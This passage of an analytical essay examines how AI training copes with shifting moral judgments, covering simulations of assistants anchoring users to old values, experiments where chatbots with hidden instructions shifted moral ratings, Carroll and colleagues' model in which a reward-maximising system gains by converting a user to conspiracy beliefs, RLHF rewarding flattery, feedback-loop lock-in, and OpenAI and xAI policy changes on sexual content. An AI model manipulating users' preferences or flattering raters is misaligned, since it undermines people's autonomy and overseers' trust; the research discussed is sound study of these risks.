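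Extrapolation also magnifies noise. Suppose a developer records a choice as +1 for refusing and -1 for complying, then forecasts each person's next answer by extending a straight line through their last two. Two answers of +1 give a forecast of +1, but a change from -1 to +1 gives +3, and Qiu and colleagues' procedure would put that comparison into the training data three times. In the week-long retest of moral dilemmas, people reversed 14% of their judgments, mostly through noise. If the other 86% stayed the same, the reversals would make up about a third of the training data.

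Qiu and colleagues admit that they can't extrapolate to moral concepts that don't exist yet, although new concepts seem to have driven much of past moral progress. A forecast based on 19th-century writing might have predicted greater concern for women's rights, but probably not a rule about AI-made nude images. They suggest that AI systems could supplement the historical data by reasoning about moral philosophy.

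ProgressGym also claims to make no assumption about which direction counts as progress, yet its predicting task gives higher scores for resembling later centuries, which in practice counts later values as better. To use such a forecast responsibly, a developer would have to know which past changes were improvements, what caused them, and whether the same causes still operate. Each step in ProgressGym also lasts a century, while the developer in the earlier example needed to know about the next sixteen months.

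### Assistants that hold users to their past values

A personal assistant can learn from one user for years, so its record of that user's values may become outdated. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind simulated what happens when such assistants influence their users while society's norms keep changing.

The simulation contains 1,000 users, each with an assistant. Lists of numbers represent the user's values (V), the assistant's record of them (M), and the values that would currently serve the user best in society (E). If we leave out random exploration and the influence of friends, the values change at each step as follows:

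change in V = α(M - V) + w(E - V)

change in M = λ(V - M)

The user learns from society at rate w, and the assistant updates its record at rate λ. The constant α measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its record. The researchers call α "alignment strength", but they admit that this usage is not standard and that "a type of AI influence" would also describe it.

If norms move at a steady speed, the user ends up trailing them by a constant distance:

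user's lag = speed of the norms × (α + λ)/(λ × w)

With the simulation's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the user is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's pull, the lag would be 20 steps. Raising α to 0.5 would increase it to 120. The assistant is always another 1/λ steps behind the user, or 10 by default.

Users and the assistants acting for them both do worse the further they are from current norms. Stronger alignment therefore lowered users' final utility, the simulation's measure of how well they fare. Tomašev and colleagues prove that any increase in α makes the outcome worse in the simplified model with one user and steadily moving norms. The loss grows roughly with the square of the norms' speed and is zero if the norms don't move.

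Sudden changes could do more lasting damage. After a very large shift in norms, simulated users with weakly aligned assistants recovered quickly, while those with strongly aligned assistants remained far from the new norms. The users with strongly aligned assistants also kept using them, because the simulated users judged an assistant only by how well it agreed with them.

### The assumptions behind the result

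Most of this result follows from two assumptions. The first is that an assistant aligned to someone's values pulls that person back towards the values they used to have. But an assistant could faithfully carry out a user's wishes without influencing their values. Then α would be zero, and the user would learn as fast as someone without an assistant. The simulation can't test whether real assistants influence people's moral views.

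The other assumption is that society's norms are always the right target. Tomašev and colleagues concede that their model can't distinguish a helpful change from a harmful one, such as an erosion of human rights, and that attachment to older values might protect people when the change is harmful. If a society came to tolerate sexual deepfakes only because they had become common, the simulation would count an assistant as a failure for continuing to remind its user of the earlier judgment.

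The proposed remedies depend on the same assumption. One is to update the assistant's record faster. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the default lag from 40 steps to 24, although the researchers warn that rapid updates could make the assistant swing back and forth. They also tried weakening the assistant's influence whenever the user was far from current norms. This let the user adapt after a sudden shift, but the assistant's record stayed near the old values and drew the user back toward them once its influence returned. Combining the weaker influence with faster updates solved this problem.

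To make these adjustments, an assistant would need to measure how far its user is from the right norms, and Tomašev and colleagues say that in practice it would have to rely on indirect signals. If it used the latest opinion polls, it would follow a user's values less closely whenever the user disagreed with the majority. The developer would also need a way to tell whether the user was unaware of the new norm or had considered it and rejected it on principle, because polls alone wouldn't show the difference.

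A model trained on one snapshot of public judgments is closer to an extension of the simulation, in which developers give all assistants the same fixed values. In that extension, users move toward those values, and groups with different norms become more alike. Faster updates from individual users weaken this effect but don't remove it.

### Asking again after the consequences

None of these methods records what people learned between one judgment and the next. Gebreegziabher and colleagues propose collecting some of that information by asking users to judge a chatbot's answer again after they have had a chance to act on it.

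They built a browser extension called BITE to do this. When a conversation concerns one of nine practical topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE asks the user to rate the answer. It then checks the emails the user opens in Gmail. If one is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows the original exchange again and asks for a second rating. It also asks permission to share the browsing history from the time in between, which otherwise stays on the user's computer.

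In interviews, participants gave reasons that a list of dated choices would have left out. One followed a chatbot's recipe and found that it was confusing and made less food than expected. Another raised a rating after reading several papers on the subject. One participant said the repeated surveys themselves had made them more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with them. Gebreegziabher and colleagues can't rule out hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome believe they should have seen it coming.

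The harm ratings are the closest thing in the study to a moral judgment. Participants changed 15 of them, each time rating the answer more harmful than before. Fifteen independent changes would be very unlikely to all go the same way by chance, but these probably came from only a few of the eight participants, and the result wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.083).

The study collected ratings but didn't train a model on them. A developer training on them couldn't rely on discounting by date. The two ratings were about 44 hours apart on average, so with a discount factor of 0.95 per month, the first would keep 99.7% of the second's weight. The developer would have to give the second rating more weight because the user knew more by then, which means recording what the user had learned. It would also have to check whether the user had learned anything about the answer from the email, which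 only suggests that something happened.

With moral questions, the person who rates a response may never see its consequences. A user who asks for a nude image of a colleague may be just as satisfied two days later, when the colleague has found the picture circulating at work. A developer that asked only its users to rate again would not hear from the colleague. It could instead show labelers accounts by people depicted in deepfakes, then ask for their verdicts again. A second group of labelers could give their verdicts again after the same interval without reading anything. If only the first group changed its verdicts, that would be good evidence that the accounts, and not the passing of time, had changed people's minds.

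## Judgments that the AI itself can change

A model that talks with people about right and wrong may change what they think, and its developer may then collect the changed judgments as training data. The developer would face the same circularity as judges whose rulings shape the expectations of privacy that later courts rely on. Discounting and forecasting, by contrast, treat changes in moral judgment as something a model has to keep up with.

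### Whether a conversation changes people's judgments

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler because the student fell asleep in class.

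After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four acts, the chatbot discussed the act and had hidden instructions to shift the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for one of the two at random if it was exactly 5. For the other four acts, the same language model chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each act again right after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the acts once more 14 to 16 days later.

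| Conversation | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral topic | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Right after the conversation, ratings had moved by about 16% of the scale towards strictness and 6% towards leniency. By comparison, two weeks of repeated headlines moved ratings by about 1.4% of the scale. Neither average after the conversation crossed the midpoint, so a developer that recorded only "wrong" or "acceptable" would have missed much of the change. The conversation had a weaker and less consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the acts.

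The paper reports standardized effects of 0.74 to 1.58 right after the conversation. Two weeks later, the largest effect was 2.07 in the summary but 2.27 in the results section. These figures seem high, since dividing the changes in the table by the ordinary spread of the ratings gives about 0.95 for strictness at both times, and 0.6 rising to 0.7 for leniency. Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the difference between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant for either strictness or leniency.

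The bigger problem is that the chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Even without a conversation, extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people repeat them, because some were extreme only by chance. To check for this, the researchers compared the discussed acts with undiscussed acts whose ratings had started on the same side of the midpoint. Right after the conversation, only the ratings of the discussed acts had moved, so this tendency doesn't explain the immediate effect.

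The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Over the next two weeks, ratings of the undiscussed acts that had started high also fell, while ratings of the discussed ones stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion persisted, but the gap between the two groups narrowed. Their check doesn't compare the first and last ratings of matched acts, which would show how much of the effect remained.

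The experiment also can't separate the effect of persuasion from that of reflection. Thinking about a case for five minutes might moderate an extreme judgment whatever the chatbot says, and people who chatted about pets didn't have that time to think about the case. Randomizing the direction of persuasion for every act would solve both problems.

### Related experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment exactly. The closest is a study in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), in which 124 people answered a set of moral dilemmas on three occasions. They first answered alone. A week later, some of them discussed 20 dilemmas with a language model that the researchers had given a moral leaning, and everyone answered again two weeks after that. The researchers measured how far people's answers followed moral rules and how far they aimed at the best overall outcome,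 and concluded that such models can change people's morality. Regression to the mean is a less likely explanation here because each model's leaning was set in advance, regardless of a participant's first answers.

People may also change their judgment without hearing any argument. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants read advice written by ChatGPT before judging the dilemma of pushing someone off a bridge to save five others. The researchers removed the reasons from some versions and presented others as coming from a moral advisor instead of a chatbot. The advice influenced judgments even without reasons. Such a change looks more arbitrary than legitimate, like the softening caused by repeated headlines.

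Together, these experiments make it likely that a chatbot can shift moral judgments at least briefly. They provide less evidence about everyday use, because the researchers wrote the instructions or chose the advice to test its influence. An ordinary chatbot might have a weaker effect in each conversation but repeat it with millions of people.

### When a system can change the preferences it serves

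In standard reinforcement learning, a fixed reward function scores each action. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with one that can change. Their model, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- the possible states of the outside world, s
- the person's possible states of mind, θ, which include preferences, beliefs and emotions
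- the actions the system can take, a
- the probability that an action in the current situation leads to a new state of the world and a new state of mind
- a reward function for each state of mind, R_θ, which scores actions as the person would in that state of mind

The system's action can therefore change both the world and the standard the person uses to judge it. Treating the person's state of mind as part of the world would still leave open which state of mind to use when scoring each action.

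Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. He becomes a believer if the system shows him the theories, but returns to his original views if it later does nothing.

| Bob's state of mind | Score for doing nothing | Score for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | -100 |
| Believer | -100 | 100 |

If the system acts three times and shows Bob conspiracy theories each time, he scores the first action by his original views and the next two as a believer.

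| Preferences used for scoring | Total for never showing them | Total for always showing them | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30 | -300 | Never |
| Current at each step | 30 | -100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Always |
| Final | 30 | 300 | Always |

If each step is scored by the preferences Bob has at that step, converting him loses 110 points at the first step and gains 90 at each later one, so there is a net gain from the third step on. Carroll's team proves a more general result for changes that can't be undone. If the person's average score after the change is higher than the best average possible without it, a system that is scored this way and looks far enough ahead will cause the change.

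Most people would probably say that Bob's initial preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues describe a second case with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she is glad it did and wants more nudges. Many people would favor Diana's later preferences but Bob's initial ones. A formula that uses only the scores can't treat the two cases differently, so a developer also needs to know what kind of change took place.

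### Eight training objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what each would do for Bob and for Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He will pursue it only if his AI assistant encourages him, and he will hate the life once he has it.

| Preferences used for scoring | Bob | Derek |
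|---|---|---|
| Current at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Converts him | Encourages him |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Those he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Current, but the AI may not alter how preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Current, looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
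| One set that the developer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Every possible set must prefer the result to inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Using initial preferences seems the safest way to avoid manipulation, but it makes Derek miserable for the sake of an ambition he no longer has. It can also lock preferences in. If Bob had already believed conspiracy theories when the developer recorded his preferences, the system would keep showing them to him, and would convert him again if he ever stopped believing them. Using the preferences that someone would have had without the AI allows for natural growth, but doesn't let the AI improve on that growth.

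Looking only one step ahead protects Bob because the reward for converting him comes later. It would fail with clickbait, which people enjoy at first but which later makes them distrust all recommendations. A system that looks further ahead would avoid clickbait, so neither a short nor a long horizon is always safer.

Under two of the objectives, the AI would leave both men alone. The rule against altering how preferences develop forbids all influence on them, while the rule in the last row allows a change if the person would prefer the result to the AI doing nothing, in every state of mind they could reach. But under both objectives, the AI would also leave Diana on the couch. An educational or therapeutic chatbot is supposed to change people, and either rule might never allow it to.

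Ordinary training already involves an implicit choice between scoring by people's initial preferences and scoring by their final ones. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to scoring by final preferences, because labelers judge a response after reading it. A response can therefore score well by flattering the labeler, sounding authoritative or leaving out information. Continuing to use an old snapshot of judgments is closer to scoring by initial preferences.

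### A model that makes a new practice seem normal

The same choice arises when many people use one model. Suppose people ask a chatbot about AI-made voice messages that imitate dead relatives. 52% of labelers prefer answers that treat the messages as an ordinary way to grieve, and the rest prefer answers that advise against them. Under the earlier assumptions about ideal training, with β at 0.1 and a starting model that gives each kind of answer half the time, the trained model will treat the messages as ordinary in 69% of its answers.

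Suppose the model's answers influence users, so that public acceptance rises by one point for every ten points by which those answers exceed an even split. The developer then collects new judgments and retrains. Acceptance rises from 52% to 54%, 57% and, after the third model, 62%. If it had started at 48%, it would have fallen to 38%. Two societies that began four points apart would end up more than 20 points apart, though neither had learned anything new about grief.

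Sampling error could even determine which way the model pushes public opinion. A survey of 1,000 people can easily be off by two or three points, so an evenly split public might appear to favor either side. Training would then turn this error into a clear tendency in the model.

The rate of influence in this example is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one. If the real rate is very small, other causes of moral change will outweigh the model's influence. If it is large, retraining won't correct the problem, because the new labels will reflect that influence. Giving recent judgments more weight would make this worse, since labels collected before the model influenced anyone would count for less.

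The developer doesn't have to intend any of this. Carroll and colleagues say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every best policy under it changes people's preferences, even as a side effect. To apply this definition, the developer has to know how preferences would have developed without the system. It could estimate this by giving a random group of users a version of the chatbot that describes the practice without taking a side, then surveying all users a year later. The difference between the groups would show the ordinary model's influence, but would miss any effect that spread from one group to the other through friends and news.

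### Evidence for and against a feedback loop

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that such loops can fix a whole population's beliefs in place. In their mathematical model, many people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. In every round, each person receives a new, imperfect piece of evidence. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which people use to update their own.

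The trouble comes from counting the same evidence twice. People treat the AI's report as independent, although it already contains what they believed in the previous round. With N - 1 people, the group becomes confident in a false answer whenever

(N - 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own.

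The left side is the factor by which recycled confidence grows each time it passes from people to the AI and back. If it is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new evidence accumulates only at a steady rate. Early errors then outweigh everything people learn later. With 100 people, the factor exceeds 1 if both weights are just above 0.1. Larger groups don't automatically meet this condition, because people may give each opinion less weight as the number of opinions grows.

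The unknown quantity in this model has a true value, but not everyone thinks moral questions have true answers. The double counting would matter even if they don't, because a developer that surveyed such a group repeatedly would find growing agreement and no drift, and would conclude that the judgment had settled.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people who consulted an AI authority about contested opinions from Reddit. In one run, the opinions started in two camps and nearly all converged after 200 rounds. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so the result shows how lock-in could happen but doesn't establish whether real people would behave this way.

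The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT models. After the release of some new GPT versions, the range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower. Such a drop would be expected from a feedback loop, but a new version can also attract different users or tasks. A narrower range of concepts doesn't mean that people agree more about right and wrong.

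Some evidence goes against the hypothesis. Qiu and colleagues found that diversity rose in some cases, perhaps because people had learned to use the models in more ways. They also note that people check facts, and that models can gain abilities from sources other than human opinion. Studies of recommendation algorithms, the closest precedent, disagree on whether the algorithms trap people in echo chambers. The loop is a plausible risk, but nobody has shown that it has changed the public's judgment of any particular act.

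### Whether any fixed target must go out of date

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a broader argument against training an AI on any fixed statement of values, whether that is a preference model or a list of principles. It combines three claims:

- Records of what people choose can't establish what they ought to choose.
- Values such as liberty and equality can conflict, with no common scale for weighing them.
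- AI creates situations that an earlier statement of values doesn't fit.

The third claim adds most to the problem of changing judgments. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to get users' consent before it acts, and labelers understand consent as explicit approval. The assistant later builds such close relationships with users that they approve things they would otherwise refuse. "Consent" could now mean either explicit approval or approval free of manipulation. The developer can't tell from the old labels which one people value, because labelers had no reason to distinguish them.

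Spizzirri argues that retraining only "replaces one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot", because the new labels still use the old concepts and the model still follows a fixed target until the next update. The target does stay fixed between updates, but the new labels need not use the old concepts. Once people notice that consent can be manipulated, a developer can explain the difference between free and manipulated consent to labelers and ask them about it. Most respondents in the ten-country survey on sexual deepfakes had known little or nothing about the practice a few minutes before they judged it. A fixed target may therefore fit new situations poorly for a while, but retraining can improve the fit if somebody has noticed the problem.

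Spizzirri also accepts that fixed targets are often good enough for limited, supervised tools, and is more worried about autonomous systems. For these, Spizzirri proposes an AI whose values keep developing through interaction with people, but admits that such values might drift or be manipulated. This approach could also strengthen the feedback loop, since the system would constantly learn from people it was influencing.

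Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, similarly describes human values as a moving target and uses the term "performative target shift" for cases in which an AI changes the values by which people will later judge it. For example, people who talk to AI systems every day may become more willing to let those systems act on their own. The systems would then seem better aligned because people's standards had changed, even though the systems had not.

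Yet Großmann also thinks developers should set the target before they test a model against it. Otherwise, they could explain away any bad outcome as unintended. Courts similarly judge negligence by what people could have known at the time. A developer can satisfy both demands by keeping a dated record of the judgments it used. It can then test each model against the judgments of its time, and separately check whether those judgments still hold and whether the model helped to change them.

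Following every change immediately would be a mistake too. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, point out that people often compromise their values temporarily and then return to them. For instance, an employee who values transparency may withhold information from a client during a negotiation because a manager asks them to. A system that updated immediately would treat this compromise as a new value.

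### Changes that people endorse

The best reply to these arguments is that people can judge the change itself. Before Diana exercises, the trainer could ask whether she wants to become someone who welcomes its nudges. She may say yes even when she is too tired to want one, whereas Bob would refuse to become a conspiracy theorist. Their answers would distinguish two cases that have identical scores. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent such preferences directly, and suggest letting people score the change from one state of mind to another.

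Spizzirri objects that preferences about how to change are themselves values, which can conflict and may need still higher preferences to resolve those conflicts. This would be a serious problem if a developer needed a final authority on every moral question. But a developer can learn a good deal without one by finding out which changes in their own judgments people reject once they know what caused them.

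The developer should ask for people's judgments before and after the AI influences them, and reveal the influence before the second answer. Asking only afterwards isn't enough, because Bob the believer will be happy with his conversion. Teng's team could have told participants about the chatbot's hidden instructions, shown them the best arguments on both sides, and asked for another rating. A second group could have received only the arguments. If ratings moved back towards their original level mainly in the first group, the original change probably depended on hiding the instructions.

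People will still disagree after reflecting, so a developer also needs a way to reach a decision. Großmann discusses a proposal by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling to align AI with principles chosen through a fair process rather than with a fixed set of values. The process can stay the same while its results change. For voice messages from dead relatives, the developer could decide in advance whom to ask, what to tell them and when to ask again, without deciding the answer.

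Großmann replies that this only moves the problem to defining a fair process. Spizzirri adds that people disagree about procedures too, and that the same procedure might give different results in a society that AI has changed. Both points are true, but people may still agree more easily on a procedure than on a verdict. People who disagree about the voice messages could accept that bereaved families should be heard and that no company should write the only description labelers see. A procedure should also allow different results after society has changed, as long as the AI didn't produce them by manipulation.

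The developer needs to protect the procedure from the model's influence. If labelers ask a chatbot what to think before they answer, or survey respondents have it fill in their forms, the developer will be collecting the model's opinions again. It can ask some people in person, without AI assistance, and compare their answers with everyone else's. It also has to include people who never chose to use the model, such as those whose pictures users upload to make sexual deepfakes. These precautions also apply when a developer invites the public to comment on its written rules.

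## Written rules for models, revised between versions

Written rules are easier to amend than a set of human labels, but someone still has to judge what the rules should be. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it first shared as a draft on 8 May 2024 (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models.

### How a document enters training

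OpenAI says in *LLM Specification*, a copy of its 2024 draft, that it intends the text partly as a guide for researchers and labelers who create data for RLHF. A labeler comparing two answers to a request for a nude picture of a colleague would then judge which one fits the rule, even if they prefer the other. Their own values still affect the choice where the wording is vague.

A model can also apply the written rules. OpenAI's Model Spec Ranker is a reasoning model that reads the rules and ranks several answers to the same request by how well they fit. OpenAI used it for research on public opinion, but Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses similar comparisons in training. When a rule changes, a developer can have a model judge the old answers again under the new wording. At the prices Lambert gives, relabeling 100,000 comparisons would cost less than $1,000 with a model and at least $100,000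 with human labelers.

Written rules depend less than ordinary RLHF on any one round of public answers. When a developer trains only on people's choices, a verdict such as "refuse" is spread across thousands of comparisons, and the developer needs different comparisons to change it. A written rule states the verdict directly, so the developer can revise the rule in response to expert advice, a new product or a lawsuit. The developer can also drop a rule the public supports or keep one the public opposes.

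OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists what usually prompts a revision: public feedback, problems found inside the company, changes in its safety policies, and new capabilities or products. A shift in public moral judgment could lead to a revision through feedback, but OpenAI describes no routine for measuring such shifts. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI put the text in the public domain and said it would publish new versions on the code-sharing site GitHub, so anyone can check what changed.

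### Public input in 2025

In August 2025, OpenAI compared its rules for models, the Model Spec, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on subjects where people disagree about the best answer, ranked four answers to each request, and explained their rankings. Participants didn't read the rules. A system called the Model Spec Ranker ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

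Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to judge. If it counts pairs of answers, guessing would give 50%. No one could expect 100%, because people don't fully agree with themselves. In the small study where chatbot users repeated their comparisons after three days, they preferred the same response only 68% of the time. OpenAI reports no such retest, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement with the ranker was noise. Some of the agreement is also suspect. OpenAI concedes that the ranker had already learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

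OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into amendments. In one, a reasoning model proposed new wording and kept the proposals that brought the ranker's judgments closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated method missed, for example about indirect signs of suicidal intent, but couldn't have read the answers from a much larger group. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so it doesn't know whether they would have recognized their own views in them.

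OpenAI staff reviewed the proposals and adopted some. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, describes one of the adopted changes. The Model Spec already allowed persuasive political writing for a general audience, and the new wording, which appears in the October 2025 version, adds that this holds whatever the topic, politician or party. According to the same summary, many participants also wanted the model to tailor political messages to particular people, and a large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI adopted neither proposal, because it considered individual political targeting too risky at scale and wanted more research and safeguards before allowing erotica.

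OpenAI had a fair reason not to simply follow the participants, who judged single answers. Someone who likes one persuasive letter has not considered the effect of a campaign sending ten million of them. OpenAI makes the same point about erotica, which participants could favor without weighing children's safety. Still, in these three cases OpenAI treated the public's views as evidence about its rules and not as binding, accepting them where they clarified an existing rule and setting them aside where they would have changed one.

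### Sexual content from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI had been considering whether to allow erotica since the first draft of its rules for models. That draft told models not to produce "not safe for work" material, which it defined, in a进passage quoted by Elizabeth Nolan Brown, as "content that would not be appropriate in a conversation in a professional setting", such as erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. OpenAI added that it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such content, because it thought developers and users should have flexibility. One of the draft's examples, which GZERO Media's *The sexy side of AI* reprints, gives a flat refusal as the correct response to a request for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train.

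By 27 October 2025, the correct response to the same request was a steamy story without explicit detail. That version (OpenAI, 2025) rules out erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activity, and extreme gore, except in contexts such as science, history, news and art. OpenAI says in it that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" and that it was looking for a way to offer one. It says it would still draw a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

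| Date | Decision on sexual content | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Refuse erotica, but explore allowing it | Users and developers should have flexibility |
| August 2025 | Do not yet adopt the public's support for erotica | More research and safeguards needed |
| October 2025 | Announce erotica for adults, but keep the written rule against it | OpenAI isn't the "moral police of the world" |
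| December 2025 | Add rules for users aged 13 to 17, including no sexualized role-play | Teenagers have different developmental needs |
| March 2026 | Drop the plan for erotica | Investors and staff worried about safety measures |

The October reason comes from Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (2025), the December one from OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), and the March one from Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026).

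OpenAI thus announced a more permissive policy and abandoned it within about five months. Nothing suggests that the public's moral view of erotica changed twice in that time. The history of a written rule is a poor record of moral opinion, whichever of two analysts' explanations for the retreat is right. Interviewed for Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), Jessica Ji pointed to growing public pressure over child safety and mental health, while Gus Hurwitz saw mainly a business decision by a company that didn't want to alarm investors.

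The October wording also handles sexual deepfakes oddly. The rule excludes them because they are erotica, and the reference to deepfakes comes in a comment about OpenAI's future plans. If OpenAI had lifted the rule for adults, it would have needed another one about the consent of the person depicted. The privacy rule in the same version wouldn't have been enough, since it covers information such as phone numbers and home addresses. OpenAI's separate usage policies also limit what people may do with its products, but they are rules for users rather than instructions to a model about what to refuse.

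### The likeness of real people

OpenAI changed its approach to people's likenesses faster than its approach to erotica, mainly through its products. When it gave ChatGPT a new image generator in March 2025, it allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out. Six months later, it launched the video app Sora, where living people had to opt in before others could use their likeness. Users could still depict historical figures. On 16 October, 16 days after the launch, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request because some users had made disrespectful ones. It also let representatives of other deceased figures opt out. The company has since decided to shut Sora down.

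Opt-out and opt-in rules differ on Kirkpatrick's question of who may authorize the use of a face, because an opt-out rule treats silence as permission. OpenAI moved from opt-out to opt-in without any survey showing that the public had changed its mind. The products also differed, though, and a realistic video with a voice may call for more caution than a still picture.

### Grok's edits of photographs

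The company xAI made a much more public correction in January 2026. Its chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X, and users found they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini or a sexual pose. Grok then posted the resulting pictures, some of which showed children, where anyone could see them, including the people in them.

| Date | Step | Days since Ofcom's first contact |
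|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, demands an explanation from X | 0 |
| 9 January | X limits Grok's image tool on the network to paying subscribers | 4 |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | 7 |
| 14 January | X says Grok's account will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing | 9 |
| Late March | OpenAI drops its plan for erotica | About 80 |
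| 2 December | The EU's ban on nudification starts to apply | 331 |

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on the weekend before Ofcom opened its investigation. Charging for the image tool did little to address the complaint, since subscribers could still use it to undress strangers in images. X announced the broader restriction five days after the charge began. Axios reports that the episode had unsettled investors by the time OpenAI gave up its plans for adult content.

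Nine days is too short for a company to collect new labels, train a model on them and test it. X described its changes as technical measures, presumably filters around the model. A developer can therefore stop a particular use long before it can retrain, provided it knows what to stop. That was hardly in doubt here, because surveys since 2021 had found that the public strongly condemned sexual deepfakes. The company was slow because it failed to act on that judgment.

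Filters are less precise than training. A filter that blocks edits of real people into swimwear will probably also stop someone from trying on a swimsuit in their own photograph. When the answer depends on who is asking and why, the developer still needs a model that can interpret the rule.

### From rule to model, and from model to replacement

OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead, and that training may lag behind the text. The dates in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that training can also change before the text does.

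| Change to the Model Spec | Model change compared with it | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025: principles for agents that act on a user's behalf | ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Rule about two months later |
| 27 October 2025: more guidance on mental health | GPT-5 retrained to recognize distress, 3 October | Rule 24 days later |
| 18 December 2025: principles for users under 18 | Next new general-purpose chat model: GPT-5.3 Instant, 3 March 2026 | Model 75 days later |

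These gaps are only a rough guide to how long a rule takes to affect behavior. The notes don't connect GPT-5.3 Instant with the rules for teenagers or specify which version of the rules OpenAI used to train which model, and staff can train on a draft before the public sees it. For mental health, OpenAI apparently decided what it wanted and trained for it before publishing the rule. Dating the company's judgment by the published text would therefore put it at least 24 days too late.

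The time from a model's release to its removal varies more.

| Model | Arrived in ChatGPT | Left ChatGPT | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 4 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 May 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 27 June 2026 | 16 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 26 August 2026 | 16 months |

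If a rule takes 75 days to reach a model, it will be about six and a half months old when a model like GPT-5.1 is retired from ChatGPT, and nearly 19 months old when a model like o3 is. In the earlier example, 55% of the public condemn an act at first, and that share falls by six points a year. About 52% would still condemn the act when the model like GPT-5.1 was retired, but only about 46% would by the time the model like o3 was. For its last nine months, the model like o3 would have been applying a judgment that only a minority of the public shared.

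These figures understate how long models stay in use. OpenAI's retirement notices apply to ChatGPT, and other companies can keep using a retired model in their own products through OpenAI's API. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* shows OpenAI offering versions of its Sol and Astra models to such companies in November 2026. A business that has tested its product with one model may have good reason not to switch, so the oldest judgments probably last longest in products whose users never see a model's name.

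A model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 without replacing it. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had found an increase in flagged content. A developer that notices a mistake can evidently undo it in days. But this kind of monitoring doesn't detect gradual changes in public opinion, so the developer will miss them unless it repeats its surveys.

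### Whether written rules are also a snapshot

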